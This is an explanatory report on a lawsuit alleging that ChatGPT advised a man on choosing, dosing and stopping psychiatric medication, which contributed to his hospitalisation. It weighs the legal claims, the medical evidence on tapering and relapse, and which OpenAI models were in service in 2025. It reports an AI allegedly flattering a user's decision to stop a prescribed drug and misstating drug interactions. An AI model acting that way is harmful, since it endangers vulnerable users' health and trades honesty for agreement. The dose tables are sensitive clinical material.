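# ChatGPT's alleged medication advice to David Rosenthal in 2025

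## The lawsuit and what is known about it

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old American, is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over medication advice he says the chatbot gave him in 2025. He alleges that it helped him choose drugs, guided him on doses and supported him when he turned away from treatment his doctor had prescribed. He says his mental health then worsened and he needed hospital treatment that year. The suit became publicly known in October 2026, and the allegations are untested.

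Public knowledge of the case rests on press reports. The original report, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, gives the main legal claim, that ChatGPT violated California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. *ChatGPT'nin tavsiyeleri hastanelik etti*, published by the Turkish news site Turktime on 19 October 2026, retells the CBS News report. The fullest account is Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), also in Turkish, which appeared a day before Turktime's article. It attributes its details to the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and states what the plaintiff alleges, but does not say how the outlet came to see it, so details that appear only there deserve some caution.

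According to Samanyolu Haber, Rosenthal lives in San Francisco and began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry. His use grew heavier, and he alleges that he became dependent on the chatbot. He also alleges that it gave him wrong information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop a prescribed mood stabiliser, a drug used to limit swings between mania and depression. He spent weeks in hospital. His lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to increase engagement more than to keep users safe, and that this is especially risky for mental health.

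Neither Turkish article names Rosenthal's lawyers, gives a case number or filing date, or fully sets out his claims and what he wants the court to order. Samanyolu Haber reports that the suit was filed in San Francisco but does not say in which court. The city has both a state trial court, the Superior Court, and a federal one. The Superior Court is much more likely, because federal courts can generally hear a dispute under state law only when the two sides are citizens of different states, and OpenAI has its headquarters in the city where Rosenthal is said to live.

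No reply by OpenAI to this suit has come to light. Turktime reports only the company's earlier general statements that it was still improving safeguards that point users in sensitive situations towards real-world support. OpenAI has answered similar suits. Kent reports in *Man sues OpenAI, alleging bad medical advice* that when Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued over medical advice, the company replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". According to CBS News, OpenAI told the parents of Sam Nelson, who died after asking ChatGPT about combining substances, that the version he used was no longer available to the public. OpenAI may well make similar arguments against Rosenthal, but both statements concern other people's chats.

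As of 19 October 2026 no court had ruled on Rosenthal's allegations, Turktime reported. No later ruling has surfaced.

### What a complaint can establish

A complaint is one side's account, but under California's Code of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs it certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. A plaintiff can therefore include claims that he expects to prove later from the defendant's own files. In a case about how a company trained and tested its software, many of the complaint's claims may be of this kind.

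The plaintiff also chooses which messages to quote. The *Winters Complaint* (2026), drafted by Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation that represents several people suing OpenAI, opens with a single ChatGPT message and describes it as one of several hundred that gave Winters inaccurate medical advice. The quotation has an ellipsis in the middle, and it does not show what Winters had just typed or whether a warning to see a doctor appeared a few lines earlier. These gaps matter for medication because a short excerpt can make it hard to tell whether the chatbot proposed a dose or repeated one the user had already mentioned.

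Verbatim quotations are still useful evidence, because OpenAI may hold its own record of the conversations and a plaintiff who invented or altered a message would run a serious risk of exposure. A lawyer's description of the chats, such as a statement that ChatGPT "supported" a decision, is weaker evidence because it includes a judgment about what the messages meant. The two Turkish accounts of Rosenthal's complaint contain only such descriptions and quote none of his exchanges with ChatGPT.

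The complete chat logs would show what Rosenthal asked, what ChatGPT answered and when, but not whether he would have stopped his medication anyway or whether stopping it put him in hospital. His condition may also have already been worsening before the chats, which could have led him to lose faith in his treatment and look to ChatGPT for agreement. A court would need medical records and testimony from the doctors who treated him to resolve these questions.

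An early win for Rosenthal would not confirm his account either. In California, a defendant often begins with a demurrer, an argument that the complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true. The judge therefore assumes the pleaded facts are true when ruling on it. If the court rejected a demurrer from OpenAI, the case would continue, but nobody would yet have examined the chats. That happens in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, and many cases settle before the public sees what discovery produced.

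### Practising medicine without a licence

Unlike an ordinary complaint about a faulty product, this suit claims that ChatGPT did a doctor's work without a doctor's licence. California has long banned unlicensed medical practice. Section 2052 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime for a person without a valid medical certificate to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both.

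The argument is over whether producing text about a user's drugs counts as treating or prescribing, since nobody disputes that ChatGPT has no medical licence. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT supplies information, as a reference book or a health website does, and that publishers need no licence to print the usual dose of a drug. A plaintiff's best answer is that ChatGPT, unlike a book, fits its answer to one person's symptoms, history and current prescriptions, which is closer to what happens in a consulting room. The word "personalized" appears beside "inaccurate" in the first lines of Tech Justice Law's complaint for Winters, presumably because personalisation makes the advice look like medical practice, while inaccuracy helps to prove harm.

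Sections 2053.5 and 2053.6 of the same California code help Rosenthal's side of that argument. These sections let unlicensed practitioners, such as herbalists, offer some kinds of care if they tell clients in writing that they are not licensed physicians and obtain a signed acknowledgement. Practitioners lose this protection if they recommend that a client stop a drug that a licensed professional has prescribed. So the legislature has already decided that a disclaimer does not excuse one of the acts Rosenthal alleges. But the provision concerns practitioners who take on clients, and approving a choice the user has already made may not count as recommending it. It is unclear whether a court would extend any of this to software.

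Pennsylvania has sued an AI company whose chatbots play fictional characters, alleging unlicensed practice under its Medical Practice Act, although the state has no law specifically on AI in health care. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) concluded that officials could read existing law the same way in any state with a broadly worded ban on unlicensed practice. California's ban is broad, and the parents of a woman with epilepsy have made the same accusation there over a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

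Section 2052 is a criminal statute, so Rosenthal cannot prosecute a violation himself, but he can base a civil claim on one. California's Unfair Competition Law allows people who have lost money or property to sue over unlawful business practices, but it offers only repayment and court orders, not damages for suffering. He could also sue for negligence. Under the state's Evidence Code, a defendant is presumed careless if it broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed, and the breach caused that injury. Rosenthal says he lost weeks to a psychiatric crisis, so a negligence claim would be worth far more to him, but it would depend on what caused the crisis. It is unknown which claim he has chosen.

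In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a newer California law, Assembly Bill 489, which applies the state's bans on falsely claiming a health-care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. The law, which professional licensing boards enforce, prohibits terms in a system's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice.

This rule probably does little to help Rosenthal. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the chats and the hospital stay he describes, and California courts presume that a new statute governs only later conduct unless the legislature clearly said otherwise. It also applies to a chatbot that poses as a health professional, regardless of whether its advice is harmful, so a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose without posing as one might not break it. Rosenthal does not allege in either Turkish account that ChatGPT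 passed itself off as a doctor. The licensing claim over his 2025 chats therefore has to rest mainly on the older ban, which legislators wrote long before chatbots existed.

### The coordinated San Francisco cases

Rosenthal's lawsuit is one of many against OpenAI. California allows one judge to manage suits from different counties when they share important questions of fact or law, and a San Francisco court has handled a group of suits against OpenAI this way since February 2026. The 3 February order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), lists actions from Los Angeles and San Francisco. The group's official number is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, according to Tech Justice Law.

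Coordination is looser than a class action. Each plaintiff keeps a separate suit, with its own facts and possible damages, while the judge deals once with the disputes they have in common. Lawyers can ask to add later cases. Tech Observer reported that Paul Hebert, who alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm over several months of 2025, sued in San Francisco on 6 May 2026 and filed his case as related to the proceeding. It also reported that most of the other plaintiffs primarily allege harm connected with psychosis. Hebert's lawyers evidently did not think that a different kind of injury ruled him out.

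Whether Rosenthal's suit belongs to the group is unknown. The February order came about eight months before the first reports of his case, and no order adding him has come to light. He would be a plausible candidate if he filed in state court. His lawyers' argument that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety is about ChatGPT's design, the natural common question in product liability cases, and it would make little sense for several judges to supervise separate searches of OpenAI's files on it. The licensing claim is a less obvious fit, though Winters, who sued in San Francisco County Superior Court, makes it too, according to Hansen in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*. Joining would give Rosenthal access to evidence about training and testing that he might struggle to obtain alone, but it would also tie his timetable to that of the other cases.

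### ChatGPT and the models behind it

An argument about ChatGPT's design has to specify what it means by "ChatGPT", because the name covers both a product and the model that generates its answers. The product is the app and website, including features such as saved conversations and safety checks. The model is a trained system, such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI can update or replace without renaming the product. Users who don't select a model get the default, which OpenAI changed during 2025, so two people who asked ChatGPT the same question in different months of that year may have received answers from quite different systems.

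Lawyers do not always distinguish ChatGPT, the product, from the model it runs on. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought for another user, refers precisely to "the GPT-4o model of ChatGPT", while the complaint for Winters uses "ChatGPT-4o", which combines the two names. The distinction can determine where a fault lies. A model that had learned in training to agree with its users would have that tendency in any product built on it. If the fault came from a feature that carried old conversations into new ones, or from a missing safety check, OpenAI could have fixed the product without changing the model. OpenAI also said in the Nelson case that the version in question was no longer available, but this means little until someone establishes which version that was.

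Nobody has publicly identified which model Rosenthal used. Both Turkish reports refer only to ChatGPT, and the only date they give for his use is its start in June 2025. His ChatGPT account may show which model it was, because the conversation history that users can download normally includes a model identifier alongside the replies.

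## The alleged advice on choosing, dosing and stopping medication

Rosenthal's reported medical conversations with ChatGPT took place between June 2025, when he began using it, and the end of that year, by which time he had been in hospital. Samanyolu Haber reports that he had a history of attention deficit and depression and that, according to the complaint, he used the chatbot for advice about his medication.

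The reports do not date the separate exchanges. Turktime lists help with choosing drugs, then doses, then support for not following the prescription, but the exchanges may not have happened in that order. The order matters to what ChatGPT's role was, and the published accounts fit either of two sequences. Rosenthal may have stopped his mood stabiliser and then asked what to take instead, in which case ChatGPT was helping him replace a treatment. Or he may have first asked about adding a drug, and a wrong answer about interactions may have made the mood stabiliser look like the problem and led him to stop it.

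The complaint may settle this, but copies are hard to find. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, linked to 13 complaints that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs filed on 13 and 14 October, and Rosenthal's is not among them. The two Turkish reports leave out:

- the names and doses of the drugs, and who supplied them;
- the diagnosis for which his doctor prescribed the mood stabiliser;
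- what he told ChatGPT about his history and his other medication;
- whether any answer included a warning or advice to see a doctor;
- whether he stopped suddenly or gradually, and whether his doctor knew;
- the diagnosis on admission, and whether he went to hospital willingly.

Because the drugs are not named, the fairest comparison for the alleged advice is with clinical standards for the drug classes relevant to his history. These are mood stabilisers, antidepressants and stimulants, which are the usual drugs for attention deficit. The reports establish only that a doctor had prescribed him a mood stabiliser.

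### Choosing a drug

"Helped him choose" could mean that ChatGPT explained how two drugs differ after a doctor had offered both, which is close to the information in a pharmacist's leaflet. It could also mean that ChatGPT proposed a drug no doctor had mentioned, which is much closer to prescribing.

It is just as unclear what Rosenthal did with the answers, and neither Turkish report says that he took a drug ChatGPT had picked. Lithium, antidepressants and stimulants all require a prescription in the United States, so to act on a suggestion he would have needed a willing doctor, leftover tablets or an illegal seller. A doctor who prescribed a drug he asked for by name would have made a separate judgement about whether he should take it. He could have bought a supplement such as St John's wort without a prescription, though it too interacts with many medicines.

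A prescriber would start with the diagnosis, because the same low mood can call for different drugs. A depressed person may have had past episodes of mania, a state of abnormally high energy, little sleep and poor judgement, and an antidepressant taken alone can set off another. *Bipolar disorder* (2014), a guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises primary care doctors to ask depressed adults about past periods of overactive or disinhibited behaviour, and to consider referring them to a specialist if such a period lasted four days or more. Antidepressant labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also call for screening patients for a personal or family history of bipolar disorder before treatment.

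Rosenthal's mood stabiliser would have been an obvious reason to ask that question. Doctors prescribe these drugs mainly for bipolar disorder, in which mania or its milder form alternates with depression. They also add lithium, a mood stabiliser, to an antidepressant when depression has not responded to treatment, so the prescription does not show that he had bipolar disorder. If he mentioned the drug, a careful answer to "which antidepressant should I take?" would have had to begin by asking why he was taking it.

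Evidence from Swedish health registers suggests that, for people with bipolar disorder, a stimulant for attention deficit that is reasonable alongside a mood stabiliser may be dangerous without one. *The Risk of Treatment-Emergent Mania With Methylphenidate in Bipolar Disorder* (Viktorin et al., 2017) followed adults with the disorder who started methylphenidate, a common stimulant. In the first three months, the rate of mania was 6.7 times as high as before among those taking no mood stabiliser, and lower than before among those taking one. The first estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.0 to 22.4), and registers cannot rule out other differences between the groups. No report says that Rosenthal took a stimulant. If he did ask about one, the safety of the answer would have depended on whether he was also about to stop taking a mood stabiliser.

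A prescriber would also ask about psychosis, meaning hallucinations or fixed false beliefs, because stimulants can trigger or worsen it. The prescriber would then consider boxed warnings, the most serious kind on an FDA label. Antidepressants carry one for suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people up to the age of 24. Rosenthal, in his late thirties, was outside that group, although doctors should watch patients of any age early in treatment. Among mood stabilisers, lithium carries a boxed warning for poisoning, lamotrigine for severe skin reactions, and valproate for liver failure, inflammation of the pancreas and harm to a developing foetus. A user who asks for "a mood stabiliser with fewer side effects" can't get a sensible answer unless he says which of these risks he can least accept.

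According to Samanyolu Haber, the complaint alleges only one kind of factual error in ChatGPT's advice on choosing medication, which concerned drug interactions. The outlet does not say which drugs were involved or whether ChatGPT understated or overstated the risk. ChatGPT may have missed a real interaction. For example, ibuprofen, which people buy without a prescription, can raise the amount of lithium in the blood to a toxic level, and valproate slows the body's removal of lamotrigine, so doctors who combine them start lamotrigine at half the usual dose. Or ChatGPT may have warned of an interaction that does not exist, or made a minor one sound dangerous. Although such a warning would seem cautious, it could have given a man already unhappy with his prescription a reason to abandon it.

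This allegation is probably the easiest of Rosenthal's claims to prove or disprove, because once the messages are public, anyone could compare them with the drug labels.

### Setting the dose

Both Turkish reports mention doses but give no figures. ChatGPT may have repeated the range printed on a label or told Rosenthal how much to take. Neither report says whether he changed a dose as a result.

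A dose can be correct for a drug and wrong for the person taking it. Drugs that doctors group together also need very different handling, as the usual adult figures on US labels show:

| Drug and use | Usual start | Next steps | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, for mania | 300 mg three times a day | Add 300 mg every three days, guided by blood levels | Lithium level, kidneys, thyroid, calcium |
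| Lamotrigine, for bipolar maintenance, with no interacting drug | 25 mg a day for two weeks | 50 mg for two weeks, then 100 mg for a week, then 200 mg | Rash |
| Valproate (delayed-release divalproex), for mania | 750 mg a day in divided doses | Raise quickly to the lowest dose that works | Valproate level, liver, platelets |
| Citalopram, for depression | 20 mg a day | 40 mg, the maximum, after at least a week | Heart-rhythm risk, mania, suicidal thoughts |

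"Start low and go slow" is therefore good advice for lamotrigine but poor advice for valproate in a patient who is already manic. Doctors start lamotrigine slowly because exceeding the recommended starting dose or raising the dose too fast may increase the risk of serious rash, which occurs in 0.08% to 0.3% of adults according to the drug's boxed warning. A patient who has missed lamotrigine for more than five half-lives, roughly a week, should restart at the initial dose. If Rosenthal stopped lamotrigine, encouraging him to return immediately to his old dose would also have been an error, even though resuming treatment sounds safe.

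Lithium is even harder to manage from a distance because an effective dose is close to a toxic one. NICE advises a blood test one week after starting and one week after every dose change until the level is stable, then every three months for the first year. Kidney disease, dehydration and some blood-pressure drugs can raise the lithium level even when the dose hasn't changed.

Laboratories interpret a lithium level on the assumption that the patient gave blood about 12 hours after the last dose. Blood drawn two hours after a tablet can show a misleadingly high level. If a user gave ChatGPT his result without the timing, it might advise him to cut a dose that was right for him.

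Antidepressants need less laboratory work, but they usually take weeks to show their full effect, so a user who reports no change after four days can't yet tell whether the dose is too low. NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022) recommends a first review, usually within two weeks of starting. At that review, the doctor asks about side effects, agitation and suicidal thoughts. If the patient has had mania, the doctor also checks whether he is sleeping less and talking faster. People becoming manic often feel well and see no problem to report, so the doctor may also ask a relative, whereas ChatGPT had only what Rosenthal typed.

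That limitation makes it more important to ask about kidney function, other drugs and recent changes, and is a good reason to decline to name a personal dose without those answers, so it does not excuse every answer. The complete chats would show whether ChatGPT asked these questions.

### Stopping a prescribed drug

The allegation about stopping medication is the most specific and most serious of the three. Samanyolu Haber reports that Rosenthal stopped taking a mood stabiliser. Turktime reports only that he chose not to follow his prescribed treatment, which could also describe a patient who never started it. The difference matters medically because withdrawal and rebound can occur only in someone who has been taking the drug, while the danger for a patient who never started is untreated illness.

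In both accounts, Rosenthal made the decision and ChatGPT supported it. If that is accurate, the chatbot's alleged failing was agreeing with him, so the known sycophancy of some 2025 models is relevant. But "supported" could mean that ChatGPT praised a sudden stop, or that it told him the choice was his and urged him to plan it with his doctor.

Supporting a decision to stop medication can be acceptable. Adults may generally refuse treatment, and some side effects call for stopping at once. Under the lamotrigine label, a patient should stop at the first sign of a rash unless the drug is clearly not the cause. A prescriber would first ask why Rosenthal wanted to stop. A tremor or weight gain might respond to a lower dose or a different drug. If he still wanted to stop, the prescriber would explain the risk of relapse, plan a gradual dose reduction with him, and decide who would watch for early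 signs of trouble.

For lithium, NICE advises a taper of at least four weeks and preferably up to three months, with close monitoring for three months after the last dose. The evidence for this caution is old but fairly consistent. *Risk of Recurrence Following Discontinuation of Lithium Treatment in Bipolar Disorder* (Suppes et al., 1991) pooled 14 studies covering 257 patients who had taken lithium for an average of 30 months. More than half of the new episodes came within ten weeks of stopping. This suggests that withdrawing the drug can itself provoke an episode, since the episodes should be more evenly spread if the illness were only returning to its natural course. *Outcome After Rapid vs Gradual Discontinuation of Lithium Treatment in Bipolar Disorders* (Faedda et al., 1993) found that patients who stopped in less than two weeks relapsed sooner than those who took two to four weeks.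 However, the patients were not randomly assigned to stop quickly or slowly, and people who stop suddenly may do so because they are already becoming unwell.

Lamotrigine and valproate also treat epilepsy, and stopping them abruptly can cause seizures. According to lamotrigine's label, two participants in its bipolar trials had seizures shortly after stopping suddenly. The label therefore recommends a taper of at least two weeks. NICE recommends at least four weeks for patients with bipolar disorder, to prevent relapse as well. Stopping is even more dangerous for people with epilepsy. In the separate epilepsy case of Bowen Wan, who died, doctors called a ChatGPT-assisted cut in lamotrigine from 400 mg towards zero unsafe, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

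When someone stops an antidepressant, doctors have to distinguish withdrawal from relapse. Withdrawal usually begins within days and can bring dizziness, nausea, vivid dreams and sensations like small electric shocks. Relapse tends to build over weeks and resembles the original illness. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) combined 79 studies and found withdrawal symptoms in 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant and 17% of those who stopped a placebo. The drug therefore accounts for symptoms in about one person in seven, and expectation or coincidence explains much of the rest. Severe symptoms affected about 3%.

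Relapse is more common. In *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, Lewis and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 478 patients who felt well enough to consider stopping to either continue their medication or taper off it. Within a year, 56% of those who tapered off had relapsed, against 39% of those who continued. Tapering eases withdrawal but does not replace the drug's protection against relapse. An answer that offered Rosenthal a sensible taper without mentioning relapse would still have left out the main risk.

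### Why equal cuts can have unequal effects

Even a gradual reduction can go wrong if each cut is the same size. The best-known example comes from selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common class of antidepressant. They block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Brain scans can estimate what share of the transporters a given dose blocks. Doctors call this share occupancy, and it follows a curve that climbs steeply at low doses and then flattens:

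occupancy = maximum × dose / (dose + dose giving half the maximum)

Horowitz and Taylor (2019), in *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms*, used such scans to argue for smaller and smaller cuts as the dose falls. Their figures for citalopram fit the formula closely with a maximum of about 92% and a half-maximum dose of about 2.9 mg. At 20 mg, for instance, occupancy is 92 × 20 / 22.9, or about 80%. Four equal cuts of 10 mg then look like this:

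| Daily dose of citalopram | Estimated occupancy | Fall from the previous dose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 86% | |
| 30 mg | 84% | 2 points |
| 20 mg | 80% | 4 points |
| 10 mg | 71% | 9 points |
| 0 mg | 0% | 71 points |

The calculation is an illustration, not a schedule to follow. The first three cuts remove three-quarters of the dose but lower occupancy by only 15 points. The fourth removes almost all the remaining occupancy. A patient could get through the first three with little difficulty, conclude that the drug was doing nothing, and become ill after the fourth.

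By the same formula, lowering occupancy in roughly equal steps of 20 points would mean reducing the dose from 20 mg to about 5.4 mg, then to 2.2 mg, 0.8 mg and finally zero. The cuts shrink from more than 14 mg to less than 1 mg. The smallest standard citalopram tablet in the United States contains 10 mg, so these doses generally require the liquid form and a prescriber willing to order it.

The curve describes an average, and people clear the drug at different speeds. Occupancy is a proxy for withdrawal symptoms, which depend on how long the patient has taken the drug and how long he stays at each dose. Horowitz and Taylor's argument rests mostly on this pharmacology rather than on trials comparing tapers. The figures do not cover lithium, lamotrigine or valproate, which do not work by blocking the serotonin transporter, so they cannot show what happened when Rosenthal stopped his mood stabiliser.

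When the dose of some drugs is cut by the same amount every week, the last cuts have the largest effect. Such a plan still sounds cautious, and a chatbot can easily generate one. Rosenthal's chats could be checked for a plan like this, but no published account says whether ChatGPT gave him one.

### Whether the advice led to the hospital stay

According to Turktime, the complaint alleges that the conversations contributed to Rosenthal's deterioration. This is a weaker claim than CBS News' headline, which describes the advice as "leading to" a mental health crisis, and it is closer to what California law requires. Jurors in a California negligence case decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct must be more than a trivial factor but need not be the only cause, and it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors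 can also reduce an award by the share of fault they assign to the plaintiff.

On the allegation about the mood stabiliser, Rosenthal would have to prove that ChatGPT's reply approved of stopping the drug or gave a false reason for stopping, and that he relied on the reply when he stopped, or stopped faster than he otherwise would have. He would also have to prove that stopping made his illness worse and that this put him in hospital. This route to liability fails if he cannot prove every step. For example, if he had thrown the tablets away the day before he asked, ChatGPT's approval could not have caused him to stop, although it might have kept him from starting again.

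That last possibility deserves more attention than it has received in the published accounts. Patients often waver after stopping a drug, and a doctor who hears about it within days can usually restart treatment. Even if ChatGPT approved Rosenthal's decision only after he had made it, the approval could therefore have done harm by delaying his return to treatment. To show this, Rosenthal would need messages in which he expressed doubt or described early symptoms and ChatGPT reassured him.

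OpenAI's most natural reply is that the illness would have returned anyway. *Predictors of Recurrence in Bipolar Disorder* (Perlis and colleagues, 2006) followed 858 patients who had recovered while in treatment at American clinics, and 48.5% of them had a new episode within two years. No report says Rosenthal had bipolar disorder, but if he did, a relapse in the second half of 2025 would have been quite possible even if he had taken his medication exactly as prescribed. He might also have stopped without ChatGPT's encouragement. *Treatment non-adherence in affective disorders* (Lingam and Scott, 2002) found that estimates of the share of patients with depression or bipolar disorder who don't take their medication as prescribed ranged from 10% to 60%, with a median of 40%.

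Cause and effect could also run the other way. A sudden burst of writing, long hours in conversation and a conviction that one no longer needs medication can all be early signs of mania. An expert for OpenAI might argue that Rosenthal's growing use of ChatGPT was a symptom of an episode already under way. He could equally have been well at the time and absorbed in a hobby. Nothing published shows which is true, and the reports do not say whether his crisis involved mania. The argument would not fully clear OpenAI, since a person in the first weeks of an episode is most likely to be harmed by a chatbot's agreement.

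Other drugs are also a possible explanation. Antidepressants and stimulants can each trigger mania, lithium poisoning causes confusion, and alcohol or cannabis can worsen many psychiatric conditions. *Risk of Incident Psychosis and Mania With Prescription Amphetamines* (Moran et al., 2024) compared patients hospitalized for a first episode of psychosis or mania with those hospitalized for other psychiatric conditions. Patients who had taken high doses of prescription amphetamine in the previous month had about five times the odds of being in the first group. If Rosenthal took a drug, or raised its dose, because of something ChatGPT wrote, the drug's effects are part of his case rather than an alternative to it.

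Lost sleep can also trigger mania in people prone to it, and heavy chatbot use can run late into the night. If Rosenthal became ill that way, ChatGPT may have contributed to his crisis without any medical advice being the cause. That would help his lawyers argue that OpenAI designed the product for engagement, but it would do little to support the claim that the chatbot practised medicine.

He may also have taken advice from friends, online forums or another doctor. Different records would point to different explanations:

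| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers led him to stop | Regular refills up to a chat about stopping, then none; messages showing hesitation before the reply and none after it |
| He would have stopped anyway | Missed refills before June 2025; earlier episodes of quitting; chats that begin with the drug already stopped |
| The illness returned despite treatment | An adequate drug level in his blood on admission; symptoms in his doctor's notes while he was still taking the drug |
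| Another drug caused the crisis | A positive drug screen or toxic lithium level; a new prescription or higher dose shortly before he became unwell |
| Lost sleep set it off | Message times running through the night before his symptoms began |
| Other people persuaded him | Texts, emails, forum posts, or instructions in a doctor's notes |

None of these records is enough alone. Pharmacy data can show that a patient collected tablets, but not that he took them. The body clears lithium within about a week of the last dose, so an undetectable level on admission would confirm that Rosenthal had stopped taking it, but not when or why. The dates have to agree across several sources, and the timestamps in the chat logs would be the most precise.

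OpenAI should be able to get Rosenthal's medical records, because patients in California who sue over their condition largely give up the right to keep relevant records private. The hospital's admission notes may be the most valuable. Staff normally ask a new patient what he has been taking, when he stopped and why, and they would have recorded the answers in 2025, months before the lawsuit became public. A note that Rosenthal had mentioned ChatGPT would strongly support his account. The lack of one would be weaker evidence against it, since people in a psychiatric crisis often cannot give a full history and few doctors then had reason to ask about chatbots.

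## Which ChatGPT models answered users in 2025

It is unknown whether Rosenthal's complaint names a model, so the best available evidence of which model he used is when he used it. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model three times between June 2025, when he began using it, and the end of the year.

The company publishes two dated lists of changes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

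| Date | Change | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | GPT-4o is already the default | Signed-in users |
| 29 January | GPT-4o update: newer knowledge, more emoji | GPT-4o users |
| 31 January | o3-mini added | Free and paid plans |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 preview added | Pro, the most expensive plan |
| 27 March | GPT-4o update: "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" | GPT-4o users |
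| 16 April | o3 and o4-mini added | Mainly paid plans |
| 25 April | GPT-4o update, reversed on 29 April because it was too agreeable | GPT-4o users |
| 14 May | GPT-4.1 added; GPT-4.1 mini becomes the fallback model | Paid plans; free users over their limit |
| 10 June | o3-pro added | Pro and Team plans |
| 7 August | GPT-5 becomes the default | Signed-in users |
| 12 August | GPT-4o returns to the menu | Paid plans |
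| 15 August | GPT-5's default personality becomes warmer | GPT-5 users |
| 3 October | GPT-5 Instant update for users in distress | GPT-5 users, and some who had selected other models |
| 22 October | GPT-5 Instant becomes the model for people without an account | Signed-out users |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 replaces GPT-5 | Paid plans first, then free |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 released; automatic switching to a reasoning model ends on the free plan | All plans; free users |
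| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o retired, with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 | All ChatGPT users |

Reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. This takes longer but tends to help with difficult questions. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, despite the "o" in its name. From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI offered both kinds under the same version number, calling the fast model "Instant" and the reasoning model "Thinking".

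The dates mark the start of each release. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "slowly rolling out", so some people still had GPT-4o for a while after 7 August. The date alone can't show which of the two models replied to a message sent within a few days of a change.

### How ChatGPT chose a model for each message

Until August 2025, a signed-in user who never opened the model menu got GPT-4o. The free plan limited use of GPT-4o, and from 14 May ChatGPT switched users who reached the limit to a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. A heavy user on the free plan could therefore have had answers from both models on the same day. Paying subscribers had higher limits and could pick another model from the menu, such as o3 or GPT-4.1, which OpenAI recommended mainly for coding.

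GPT-5 made it harder to trace an answer to a specific model, because selecting GPT-5 no longer meant selecting a single model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a unified system in which a router selects either a quick response or longer thinking, based on signals such as how difficult the question looks and whether the user has asked for careful thought. Two questions in one conversation could go to different models without the user choosing either.

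On 12 August OpenAI added three settings for GPT-5. Under "Auto" the router selected the model, while "Fast" and "Thinking" let the user choose. Subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan, could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller version. Free users had a much lower limit on GPT-5 and were also moved to a smaller model when they reached it.

After the switch to GPT-5, ChatGPT also used the new model to continue old GPT-4o chats when users reopened them. If Rosenthal began a conversation about his medication in July and returned to it in late August, the earlier and later replies could have come from different models, with nothing in the text to mark the change. Paying users, but not free users, could select GPT-4o again from 12 August.

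By early October, OpenAI was also routing parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. After the 3 October update, it sent them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore have received some answers from GPT-5 Instant.

It is unclear whether a question about stopping a mood stabiliser would have triggered this. A person asking for a dosing schedule may show no distress, and someone becoming manic may sound delighted.

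The same question could therefore reach several models, depending on when and how a user asked it. Suppose that someone on the free plan typed "Can I stop my mood stabiliser?" on three dates:

- On 1 July, GPT-4o would have answered, or GPT-4.1 mini if the user had reached the limit.
- On 1 September, the router would have chosen between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models, with a smaller model again as the fallback.
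- On 15 December, GPT-5.2 Instant would normally have answered unless the user had asked for Thinking.

This timeline does not apply to spoken conversations, because ChatGPT's voice feature had its own models. In September 2025, OpenAI was still improving a version that ran on GPT-4o mini. If Rosenthal spoke to ChatGPT, a model from the GPT-4o family may have answered him after August even if he was on the free plan. Neither Turkish report says whether he typed or spoke, or whether he had a paid plan.

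### Which models could have answered Rosenthal

GPT-4o most likely answered Rosenthal in his first conversations in June 2025, though GPT-4.1 mini may have done so if he was on the free plan and sent many messages. This identification is reasonably firm, but it covers only the conversations involving the poems. The alleged exchanges about medication have no public dates, so nobody can yet match them to a model.

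OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable GPT-4o update on 29 April, at least a month before Rosenthal started, so that release did not produce any advice he received. The version that replaced it may have had the same tendency in a milder form.

GPT-5.2 is also very unlikely to have given the advice that allegedly led to Rosenthal's hospital stay. OpenAI released it on 11 December, leaving less than three weeks of the year for him to receive the advice, act on it, become seriously ill and enter hospital. Three periods remain, and the case would differ depending on which one the advice came from.

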